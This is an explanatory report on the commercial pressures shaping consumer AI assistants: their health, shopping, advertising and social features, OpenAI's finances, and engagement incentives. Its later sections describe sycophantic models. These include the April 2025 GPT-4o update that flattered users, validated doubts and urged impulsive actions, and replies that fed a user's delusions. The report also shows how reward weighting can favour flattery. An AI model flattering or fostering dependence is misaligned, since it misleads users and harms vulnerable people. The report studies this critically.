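# Health, shopping and social features in consumer AI assistants, and the commercial pressure behind them

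## The assistants, the companies behind them and how they earn money

A consumer AI assistant is a general-purpose AI product that people talk to in ordinary language, by text or voice. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Google has Gemini, Anthropic has Claude, Microsoft has Copilot, and xAI, founded by Elon Musk, has Grok. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has Meta AI and, since September 2026, Muse. More than a billion people use such products, and most are free users, meaning they have no paid subscription. The Gemini app alone had reached 1 billion monthly users by August 2026, according to *Google Gemini Passes 1B Monthly Users, 63% Now Use Voice* (Southern, 2026).

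Most of the companies behind the assistants are frontier labs, which train some of the most capable AI models of their time. This training is very expensive. Since 2025 the companies have connected their assistants to medical records and online shops, put advertising in some of them, and opened social feeds of AI-generated video. Critics argue that the need to earn more money influences which features a lab builds or how its models behave, and that this commercial pressure will make assistants work against their users' interests. The companies reply that they have little to gain from an assistant people distrust.

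No two companies offer the same mix of features.

| Company and assistant | Health | Shopping | Advertising | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT | Health tab for linked records and wearables | Product listings, virtual try-on, agents that buy | Yes, since early 2026 | Sora video feed, opened 2025, shut 2026 |
| Google: Gemini | Gemini-based coach for Fitbit users | Checkout in Search and Gemini | In Search; planned for Gemini | AI video tools in YouTube |
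| Anthropic: Claude | Record links for US subscribers since January 2026 | Through connected apps and a browser agent | Promised in February 2026 to carry none | None |
| Meta: Meta AI, Muse | Muse links to health apps | Muse buys on the open web | Meta AI chats inform ads in most countries; Muse chats do not by default | Vibes video feed |
| Microsoft: Copilot | Copilot Health, since March 2026 | Copilot Checkout, since January 2026 | Yes | Group chats |
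| xAI: Grok | No separate product by early 2026 | No checkout by early 2026 | Musk announced ads in answers in August 2025 | Part of the social network X |

Google's entry under advertising is the least certain. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) reported on 5 December 2026 that a job listing at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, revealed a plan for ads in Gemini based on users' conversations. A job listing is decent evidence of a company's intentions, but it doesn't reliably show what the company will release or when.

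### The model and the product around it

ChatGPT has two layers, the model and the product. The model is a large neural network that takes in text, images or sound and produces a reply. The product is the ordinary software around it. This software selects the model that replies, adds instructions the user does not see, gives the model tools such as web search, and displays the buttons.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) show both layers changing separately. In October 2026, OpenAI gave one model, GPT-6 Sol, to business customers and subscribers to its Plus and Pro plans, and another, GPT-6 Luna, to free users and subscribers to its Go plan. That month it also added a "Try on" button to listings for clothes and accessories, which uses a selfie to generate a picture of the user wearing the item. The button changed how the app presents products and needed no change in how the model compares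 them.

Commercial pressure can shape the product, where outsiders can often see it, or the model's training, where they have to run tests to find it. The two also overlap. For example, Meta's release of Muse Spark, the model that now powers its assistants, included a shopping mode, and *Life After Llama* also noted a specific investment in health.

### Memory

A model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. The software around it creates what users experience as memory by saving notes about the user or searching old chats, then adding the relevant pieces to the text the model receives before it replies.

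The notes that Muse stores are useful to the user. Meta (2026) gives the example of planning a dinner party, where Muse can turn a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list and account for friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. The user may have mentioned those restrictions only once, weeks earlier. The same notes also form a profile of the user and, in this example, of friends who never signed up.

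Users can limit what the assistants remember. Meta says Muse deletes specific things on request. ChatGPT users can keep a project's memory within that project. They can also start a temporary chat, which by default neither uses memory nor adds to it, though since August 2026 OpenAI has let users start one that does use memory.

### Plugins

A plugin links an assistant to another service the user has an account with, such as email, a calendar or a bank. After the user signs in to that service and approves access, the model can request actions from a list, such as searching the user's email for a word. The product carries out each request and adds the result to the model's input as text.

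ChatGPT's agents could connect to more than 4,000 apps this way by September 2026, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. Google started later, opening a preview in October 2026 with more than 50 connected apps in Search and Gemini. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Google opens preview for third-party apps inside Search and Gemini* that the announcement left out fees, data terms and how Google will rank the apps. Ranking matters because, if two grocers both have plugins, it determines which one the assistant tries first. OpenAI has explained at least part of how it ranks plugins. Since August 2026, its recommendations have favoured those that people keep using after they install them.

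The accounts that people can link to their assistants have become more sensitive. Muse users can link health, payment and smart-home services as well as email, according to ChannelNews' *Meta's New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop*. ChatGPT users in the United States can link their bank accounts, and free users have been able to since October 2026.

Default settings have a large effect because few people change them. ChatGPT's standard plugin setting, "Allow low-risk actions", lets it use linked data whenever that seems relevant and requires it to ask only before doing something sensitive, such as emailing the data to another person. In September 2026 OpenAI extended this default to new health connections. Its reason was that more than 70% of its Health users had already chosen to skip the repeated permission requests. Convenience is a fair argument for the change, but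 new users who want those requests now have to find the setting.

### Agents

An agent is an assistant that carries out a task over several steps instead of only answering. Given a goal, the model proposes an action, such as opening a web page. The product performs the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. This repeats until the task is finished or the agent needs the user's approval.

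OpenAI's version for everyday life is the dot, which it introduced on 29 September 2026. Each dot has its own computer and browser in OpenAI's data centres, so it keeps working after the user closes the app. The user gives it a goal, links the apps it needs and sets what it can do on its own. It can also start the conversation. In October OpenAI began a US trial in which dots text users with updates. At launch only the more expensive plans included dots. On 2 December OpenAI extended them worldwide to Plus, a cheaper consumer plan (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

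Meta's Muse, by contrast, is free for most uses. It too runs on its own cloud computer, and it fills in forms, books travel and negotiates prices. Meta says that a second program on the same machine, the Sentinel, checks everything Muse tries to send to the internet, and that Muse asks the user before making a purchase or sending an email. It pays with a one-time card number, so the shop never sees the real one. All of this is Meta's own account of its design. Google's Gemini Spark, a personalised assistant, was available in the US and several other countries by July 2026, according to IANS's *Gemini app now has 950 million monthly active users* (2026).

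### Training on chats

Companies also use conversations to train later models. Engineers can see from chats what people ask and where the current model fails, and a model can learn from the better exchanges. Meta uses Muse users' interactions unless they opt out. ChatGPT has a "model-improvement" setting that controls whether chats are used this way.

Training is separate from memory. Memory brings a user's past into that user's own future chats, while training changes the model that everyone uses. A control over one may not affect the other. For example, ChatGPT's locked chats use a PIN to hide a conversation from other people, such as a flatmate, but OpenAI notes that locking doesn't change the retention and model-improvement settings, so it doesn't limit what OpenAI can do with the chat.

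Advertising is a third possible use of the same conversations, and it has its own rules. Meta says it does not share Muse conversations with its ad systems. A person who wants to know what happens to a chat about, say, a pregnancy therefore has to check the rules for all three uses.

### Four ways to earn

Subscriptions are the oldest source of income from assistants. ChatGPT's plans run up to Pro 500, at $500 a month, and TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* lists Muse's paid tiers at $20 and $100 a month. Subscriptions give companies a reason to make their assistants useful enough that people renew, and to keep their best models and largest allowances behind the paywall. They give companies little particular reason to encourage long sessions, since heavy users pay the same as light users and cost more to serve.

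Business sales come from employers who buy accounts for their staff and from developers who pay to build on the models. These customers pay for reliability, confidentiality and finished work.

A service can earn more from advertising when it has many users who return often and it knows what each of them might buy. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) argued that OpenAI's new ad business benefits as people bring more of their private lives to ChatGPT.

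Fees on purchases, finally, reward completed sales. An assistant that talks somebody out of a bad sofa earns no fee on the sofa.

Most of the companies combine several of these, as Meta plans to do with Muse. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Muse should be free for most people, with businesses paying a fee on the transactions it helps bring about. Heavy users and companies will subscribe, and users will be able to choose to connect Muse to the systems that personalise content and ads across Meta's apps. That connection must remain a real choice to be consistent with Meta's promise to keep Muse chats away from advertising. Google is building its audience first. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that agents will come to Google Search next, with monetization to follow.

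One of OpenAI's examples shows how much the source of income can matter. A dot notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the owner approves, starts a refund request. If a company sells subscriptions, this refund is good advertising for its product. If it takes a cut from the shop instead, the refund brings in nothing and annoys the business that pays the fee. OpenAI earns money from both subscriptions and advertisers, so both considerations apply to it. These incentives don't prove that any assistant behaves badly, but they are a reason to check.

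### What people use assistants for

The most detailed evidence comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a working paper by OpenAI's economic research team and the Harvard economist David Deming. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations. Software sorted the messages by topic without the researchers reading them. In mid-2025, about 700 million people used ChatGPT each week and sent about 2.5 billion messages a day. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

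Commercially important topics made up a small share of messages. Health, fitness, beauty and self-care together accounted for 5.7%, products to buy for 2.1%, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%, while tutoring alone accounted for about 10%. But people sent 2.5 billion messages a day, so these shares work out to roughly 140 million daily messages about health and self-care and more than 50 million about things to buy.

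Health-related questions also fall into different categories. Another summary, United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, lists a question about what to look for in a health plan under "seeking information" and a customised workout plan under "practical guidance". The health plan question would interest an insurer far more, but the 5.7% probably doesn't include it. OpenAI has counted insurance questions separately, at 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week, according to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*. That is only about one in ten thousand messages at mid-2025 volumes, but it is still a lot of people choosing a policy or disputing a bill.

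Newer, less detailed data show the same trend. Axios reported that work-related messages on consumer accounts declined steadily from July 2024 to December 2025, in a sample of 100,000 conversations. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* found that the balance between work and personal use continued in line with past trends in early 2026. But the figures leave out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has probably drawn technical work away from the chat window. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, also leaves out accounts that employers manage, and OpenAI warns that it likely underrepresents business use. The shift may therefore reflect people doing their work elsewhere as much as people using ChatGPT more in their private lives.

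Agents make a bigger difference than any of this. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2026 that shopping was the most common use of Muse. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up within a month and a half, and more than a quarter of those using it shopped with it, spending an average of over $200 per purchase. That quarter isn't comparable with ChatGPT's 2.1%, because it is a share of people rather than messages, so someone who shops once a month counts fully towards it but adds very little to the 2.1%. Early adopters of a shopping-friendly agent are also not typical users, and Zuckerberg had reason to present Muse favorably to investors. Even allowing for all that, people seem willing to let an assistant spend their money within weeks of starting to use it.

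## Commercial pressure and the argument that it harms users

Commercial pressure is a need for money that changes what a lab builds or how its models behave. It is narrower than the profit motive, which every company has. Adding a feature because subscribers will gladly pay for it is ordinary business. A lab is under commercial pressure when it would have chosen differently if it had more money, for instance by leaving adverts out of a product.

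Labs may also add features because staff think they will help people, or because the conversations they bring in can be used to train the next model. A lab that wants training data needs varied, candid conversations and has little reason to care what users buy, which is an advertiser's main concern. In practice the motives overlap, because a more useful and better-trained assistant also earns more.

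### Telling pressure from demand

A feature can be both popular and profitable, so its launch alone is weak evidence of why the company built it. Default settings, the ranking of shops and the limits on free accounts are better evidence, because the company could have decided them either way. If a choice makes money and most users would reject it if asked, commercial pressure is the more likely explanation.

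Anthropic lets US subscribers link their medical records even though it has promised to carry no advertising, which suggests that people want to link them. User demand is a much less plausible explanation for adverts in a chat. The timing of a release is weaker evidence of commercial pressure than it looks, because the labs release something almost every week and any release will follow some piece of bad financial news. Commercial pressure can also end features, and may explain why OpenAI closed its Sora video feed in 2026.

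Internal documents are better evidence than any of these, and the press obtained one in December 2026. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a 3 December memo in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replaced user numbers with "time-discounted revenue" as the company's main measure. The term means expected future income, reduced more the longer the company has to wait for it. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $110 due next year counts as $100 today.

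The fullest account is 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg's. Brockman asked all staff to consider a project's effect on revenue before going ahead with it, and suggested that most projects look about six months ahead. He considered weekly users only a proxy, since someone still has to turn them into revenue. He also said staff should accept the pressures that go with a disciplined business but "resist those which get in the way of the mission", in the wording of Faisal's *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (2026).

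So revenue now influences what OpenAI builds, on the president's instruction. The memo gives no evidence about whether revenue also influences how ChatGPT answers. If anything, a company that tracks revenue has slightly less reason to seek visits that earn nothing.

### OpenAI's finances

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers in early December 2026, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). About one weekly user in twelve pays. In February, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers. That subscriber count left out business plans, which the December count includes, so the number of paying consumers may not have doubled.

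Revenue has also grown fast, but spending has grown faster. OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. The most quoted figure for that year is a loss of about $38.5 billion, which Zitron (2026) first reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, but it is a poor measure of the cost of running ChatGPT. Most of it was an accounting charge from the company's change of legal structure, according to 赵 (2026) in *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍*. The operating loss, which compares revenue with the costs of running the business, was $20.9 billion, or about $8 billion without share-based pay and other non-cash items.

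The 2026 figures are worse even on the simplest measure, cash burn, the amount by which payments exceed receipts. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It expects $35 billion in revenue in 2026, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). The burn would therefore be nearly 130% of revenue. A year earlier, OpenAI had expected 57%, according to Fortune (2025).

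Much of the future spending is hard to avoid. OpenAI has computing commitments of $750 billion through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). Meanwhile, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* put its annualised revenue (the current monthly rate times twelve) at about $50 billion at the end of November. That figure had barely moved in two months and was almost 20% below the company's internal target. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter, that advertising was growing quickly and that the company was still at a very early stage.

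Investors have covered the shortfall so far. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* announced $110 billion of new investment. By the autumn the company was struggling to raise $20 billion, after lowering its target from $30 billion, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). It now plans to list its shares in the first half of 2027. A listing would bring in cash, but OpenAI would then have to explain its revenue to shareholders every quarter.

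### Companies with other sources of income

Anthropic had about $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 1.7 times as much as OpenAI, according to 虎嗅网. Its operating loss was $567 million, compared with about $13.5 billion at OpenAI. Landymore attributes Anthropic's position to business customers, who buy its agents and coding tools. Anthropic therefore has much less need to make money from free Claude users. Commercial pressure on a company like this is more likely to affect how early it releases a model or how far it gives in to a large customer.

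Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising on older products, which are profitable enough to fund a free assistant for years, so neither company needs Gemini or Muse to cover its costs soon. But both already have the advertisers, the sales staff and the systems for measuring whether an advert worked, so adding adverts to an assistant is cheap for them. Google also loses advertising income by waiting, because people can take their shopping questions to an assistant without adverts instead of Search.

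### The argument in four premises

The case against the labs comes in many versions. Most of them rest on four premises.

1. Free users cost more than they bring in.
2. The companies will fill the gap from attention, data or transactions.
3. Those sources of income reward conduct that departs from the user's interest.
4. Promises, competition and law are too weak to prevent it.

If all four are true, assistants will end up working against their users at least some of the time. Nobody in the company has to intend this. A team might test two designs, keep the one that earns more, and do the same the next month.

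Premise 1 matters less than its place in the list suggests. It explains why companies are in a hurry, but a company that already makes a profit on every free user can still want a bigger profit. Meta had no gap to fill when it built its advertising business into what it is now. A critic can therefore drop premise 1 and keep most of the argument, but little is left without premise 2 or premise 3. Premise 2 can be read weakly, as the claim that some of the money will come from attention, data or transactions, or strongly, as the claim that most of it will.

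### What a free user costs

The first premise can be expressed as the amount each free user must bring in per month to cover the cost of serving them, after subtracting the surplus from subscribers. That amount depends on assumptions because OpenAI doesn't publish the cost of serving a free user.

Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts OpenAI's inference costs at $8.4 billion in 2025 and projects $14.1 billion for 2026. Inference is the computing that produces replies, so these figures exclude training. We guess that half of the 2026 amount goes on free users, a quarter on consumer subscribers and a quarter on businesses and developers. We also assume an average of 1 billion free users over the year, which fits the growth from 900 million weekly users to 1.2 billion after subtracting subscribers. Finally, we assume that consumer subscriptions bring in $15 billion. OpenAI expects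 total revenue of $35 billion, with more than half from businesses and a little of the rest from advertising.

Free users then cost about $7 billion a year, or 59 cents each per month. Subscribers pay $15 billion and cost about $3.5 billion to serve, and the difference is 96 cents per free user per month. On these assumptions, subscribers cover the cost of free users and leave a surplus of 37 cents per free user per month.

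The answer changes with less favourable assumptions. OpenAI's overall cash burn overshot its forecast by 80%, so Sacra's projection could easily be too low.

| Assumptions | Monthly cost of a free user | Subscriber surplus per free user | Amount each free user must bring in |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $0.59 | $0.96 | Nothing |
| Serving costs twice as high | $1.18 | $0.66 | $0.51 |
| Serving costs twice as high, subscriptions bring in $10 billion | $1.18 | $0.25 | $0.93 |

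A second estimate, based on prices, is much lower. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price that developers pay for GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $0.20 per million tokens of input and $1.20 per million tokens of output, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). A token is a word or part of a word. Free users now get a later Luna model. In mid-2025 the average ChatGPT user sent about 107 messages a month. If each message involves 2,000 tokens of input, including earlier parts of the chat, and 500 tokens of output, a month's messages cost about 11 cents at the July 2026 prices. This estimate leaves out images, voice, web searches and any long hidden reasoning, and the price developers pay isn't the same as OpenAI's own cost. Still, the earlier figure of 59 cents may well be too high.

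Advertising was bringing in about $3 billion a year by early December, or 23 cents per free user per month if it all came from them. The average free user is therefore unprofitable if serving them costs 59 cents a month, but already profitable if it costs 11 cents. Premise 1, taken literally, may be false for OpenAI, and nobody outside the company can tell.

OpenAI as a whole spends far more than it earns, and serving free users accounts for only a small part of the gap. In 2025 its research costs were $19.2 billion, while the direct costs of its revenue were $7.5 billion. The Decoder reported an earlier forecast of $32 billion for training alone in 2026. To cover the whole $45 billion cash burn, each free user would have to bring in $3.75 a month, several times the cost of serving them.

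OpenAI would probably object to such a sharp division. A spokesperson said in November 2025 that all its infrastructure spending went towards serving its customers, including hundreds of millions of consumers, and free users do benefit from better models. But this makes the critics' case easier, because they can replace premise 1 with the claim that the company spends more than it brings in, which the accounts confirm, and go on to premise 2.

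The total cost of serving users rose by about two thirds from 2025 to 2026, on Sacra's figures, which weakens the usual objection that the problem might solve itself as each user gets cheaper to serve. Luna's price cut does suggest that a simple answer costs far less than it did. But the total has risen, partly because there are more users and partly because people ask for more. An agent that spends an hour comparing flats uses many times the computing of one answer. Cheaper answers also don't reduce the cost of training, where most of the money goes.

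### How OpenAI could fill the gap

Investors can keep filling the gap for a while, and OpenAI can cut its costs by giving free users smaller models and tighter limits. Both options are limited, as the trouble with the $20 billion round shows, so the remaining option is to get more money from customers.

Subscriptions are the revenue source that conflicts least with users' interests, since the person who pays is the person the assistant serves. OpenAI has given people new reasons to subscribe, such as its dots. But if each new subscriber left OpenAI with $10 a month after serving costs and payment fees, it would need another 375 million of them, on top of the 100 million it has, to cover this year's cash burn. About 40% of all weekly users would be paying, compared with 8% now. Subscriptions can clearly keep a free version running, but they are unlikely to pay for $750 billion of computing.

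Business sales are a better objection to the strong reading of premise 2. Brockman said in November 2026 that most of OpenAI's revenue came from business customers, as Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. In the December memo, he said he expected frontier general reasoning models to be the most important basis of revenue for the next two years. Selling capable models, mainly to people at work, doesn't depend on holding anyone's attention. Anthropic's results suggest that such a plan can succeed.

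It might not succeed quickly enough for OpenAI, though. At the end of November, its business sales were running at $25 billion a year or slightly more. If they doubled again and OpenAI kept 60% of the extra revenue after serving costs, it would have another $15 billion a year, a third of the 2026 cash burn. That 60% is in the middle of OpenAI's forecast range for its margins. Business income also doesn't shield the consumer product from commercial pressure, because Brockman asked staff to weigh the revenue from every project, including consumer projects.

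Advertising made up only about 6% of OpenAI's revenue in early December, but it supplied roughly a fifth of recent growth. From July and August to the end of November, annualised revenue rose by about $10 billion, from $40 billion to $50 billion, and advertising's part of it rose from $1 billion to $3 billion. The one-fifth share is approximate because the months don't match exactly and the figures are rounded. Managers were looking hard for any increase in revenue at the time, and a source that grows this fast will get far more staff and attention than its present size would suggest.

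For OpenAI, the weak reading of premise 2 is already true, but the strong reading is false for now. Meta's planned transaction fees for Muse bring it closer to the strong reading, while Google's plans for Gemini are still unclear. Premise 2 is false for Anthropic as long as the company keeps its promise.

### Advertising as the price of free access

Defenders of advertising can accept premise 2 but deny that it is bad. Eleven in twelve ChatGPT users pay nothing. Some could afford to pay, but for many people even a cheap subscription is a serious expense, and a good assistant may be the nearest thing they have to a tutor or a lawyer. If adverts are needed to keep it free, they may think that a fair exchange, as they do with television.

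This is a real benefit, and critics who would ban advertising should explain who would pay instead. The free-user calculation weakens the argument on its first set of assumptions, under which subscribers already cover the cost of free access and the advertising money goes towards training and data centres. On the harsher assumptions, free access does need other income, of 51 to 93 cents a month, and advertising is an obvious way to raise it.

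Advertisers also pay most to reach people with money to spend, and little to reach someone too poor to subscribe. Wealthier free users would therefore generate most of the income, and poorer ones would benefit from it. That is a decent way to share the cost, but it also means the company has most to gain from influencing the users who could have afforded an assistant without adverts.

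## Engagement as a goal, and models that please too much

Engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product, is worth money to a lab under most business plans, because people who come back every day see more adverts and are probably the most likely to subscribe. Engagement is therefore a good test of the third premise, that the companies' sources of income reward conduct against the user's interest.

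Engagement, usefulness and emotional dependence are different things. Companies measure engagement by daily users, return visits or time spent. Usefulness is how much better off the user ends up, which is much harder to measure. A user is emotionally dependent if they need the assistant for comfort or company and would find losing it painful.

Engagement and usefulness often go together. A student who opens ChatGPT every evening because its algebra explanations work is both engaged and better off. But a tenant who settles a dispute with one good letter and doesn't return for a month has gained more, and barely shows up in the usage figures.

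They can also conflict. Longreads (2025) excerpted a New York Times report by Kashmir Hill about a Mr Torres, who had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality. ChatGPT's replies told him that the world existed to contain him and that he was waking up. A count of daily users includes both the student and someone who returns every day for replies like these, and does not distinguish between them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, told Hill that a person slowly going insane looks to a corporation like "an additional monthly user".

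A company could tell the two apart by checking what the conversations contain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They reported that in early 2025 the company searched chats for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

### How engagement reaches a model

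A model can keep people talking without being instructed to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. User approval can influence the result at several points in that process.

1. Engineers take a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text and train it on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes answers to many prompts. Reward signals, which are numerical scores, rate each answer on such things as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
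3. Staff test the candidate versions and then run an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.
4. Managers choose the version to release.

The weight of each reward signal can change which answers training favours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. The two are equal when approval makes up one third, so a fairly small increase in its weight can make training favour flattery while quality still counts for most of the score.

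Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this is inaccurate or bad for the user. Ratings encourage it because people give them straight away, often before they can tell whether the answer was good. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant can click thumbs-up at once, but may not learn for a year that the praise was wrong.

Choosing which version to release can have a similar effect, even if the reward signals don't include engagement. If five candidates happen to differ in how much they flatter, and flattery brings people back, the candidate with the highest return rate will tend to be one that flatters more. Choosing among five candidates has a much weaker effect than a whole training run, but a lab repeats the choice with each update. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model, in about a year.

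### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released one of those updates on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI was more worried that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter account from the week of the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

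The new version did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in the A/B test liked it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B test results looked good.

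Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to this version, known internally as HH, and that this helped it stand out from the other candidates. In its own account, OpenAI mentions "usage patterns" only as one of the things it compares. Both accounts could be right. If the employees are right, OpenAI chose a sycophantic model partly because it was more engaging.

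The version OpenAI restored, called GG, was one of the "last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Users are good at noticing blatant flattery, and public complaints got rid of it within days. A milder form, which users may well enjoy, stayed in place for months.

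None of this proves that OpenAI wanted its model to flatter users. Training on ratings is sensible, with careful limits, because a thumbs-down often means that an answer was wrong. The evidence for commercial pressure is the release decision, in which staff trusted favourable usage figures over a warning about quality.

### Growth targets and OpenAI's reply

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the Times that when OpenAI hired a firm to track usage in early 2023, the move was controversial among colleagues, who had judged their work by how impressive it was. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

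In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. That October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and would let ChatGPT be more like a friend again. Users could soon choose a "friendly" or "quirky" personality.

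OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company looks at whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This fairly describes the student with the algebra problems, and most ChatGPT users are probably more like the student than like Torres. But OpenAI can't identify the exceptions from return visits, so this measure is adequate only if the company also measures harm and gives it enough weight to overrule growth. It did so in August 2025, when it accepted a less popular model, but within two months it was treating the loss of popularity as an emergency.

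The 5% goal is more than a year old, and OpenAI has since made revenue its main measure, but it still earns money from a visit when it shows the user an advert.

### Measurements of sycophancy and reliance

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the largest early study of how ChatGPT affects people's emotional lives. They analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. The people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. The new humanlike voice mode, which the researchers had suspected of worsening these outcomes, made no difference.

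That result counts against treating extra use as a sign that users are doing well, because if it were, the heaviest users should have been among the best off. The result doesn't show that heavy use harms people, since lonely people may simply talk to ChatGPT more.

After GPT-5's release, OpenAI also estimated how common serious problems were. In a sample of conversations, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that meant about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. At today's 1.2 billion, the same rates would give 840,000 and 1.8 million. But many people have psychotic or manic episodes that don't involve a chatbot, so the 0.07% isn't a count of people whom ChatGPT made ill. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations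 with ChatGPT, which is a minimum because reporters can find only some of the cases. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died.

Later models have improved in some ways. A team from Stanford University and Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The MIT researchers also found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises, but it still did poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots, which is the problem most closely tied to engagement.

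Anthropic has published some of the few sycophancy rates from real conversations, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and Anthropic described these two subjects as exceptions. Since Claude carries no adverts and Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, engagement targets do not explain these rates well. A model can learn to please people from ordinary human ratings, and people seem to want agreement most on questions with no checkable answer. Removing the commercial motive would probably reduce sycophancy but not end it.

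These figures come from different tests with different definitions, so they can't be used to rank the companies. They also go out of date quickly. For example, the most detailed independent tests of ChatGPT finished before OpenAI moved its users to GPT-6.

### Companion characters

A companion character is a chatbot with a personality, and often a face, that a company offers as a friend or partner. Dependence is close to the purpose of such a product. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told a US Senate hearing that companies design AI companions to create emotional attachment (Torney (2025)).

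OpenAI encountered this problem two years before it launched ChatGPT. In 2020, Replika, an app for creating AI friends, was using OpenAI's technology, and many of its customers fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Some OpenAI staff thought the arrangement was too risky, while others argued that adults should decide for themselves. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, later said that some harm to users had been foreseen.

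Frontier labs have since moved closer to this market. xAI gave Grok animated companions in July 2025, including a flirtatious anime character called Ani. OpenAI announced erotic conversations for adults that autumn but then held them back. Citing press reports, Torney has said one reason was that OpenAI's age estimates missed too many teenagers.

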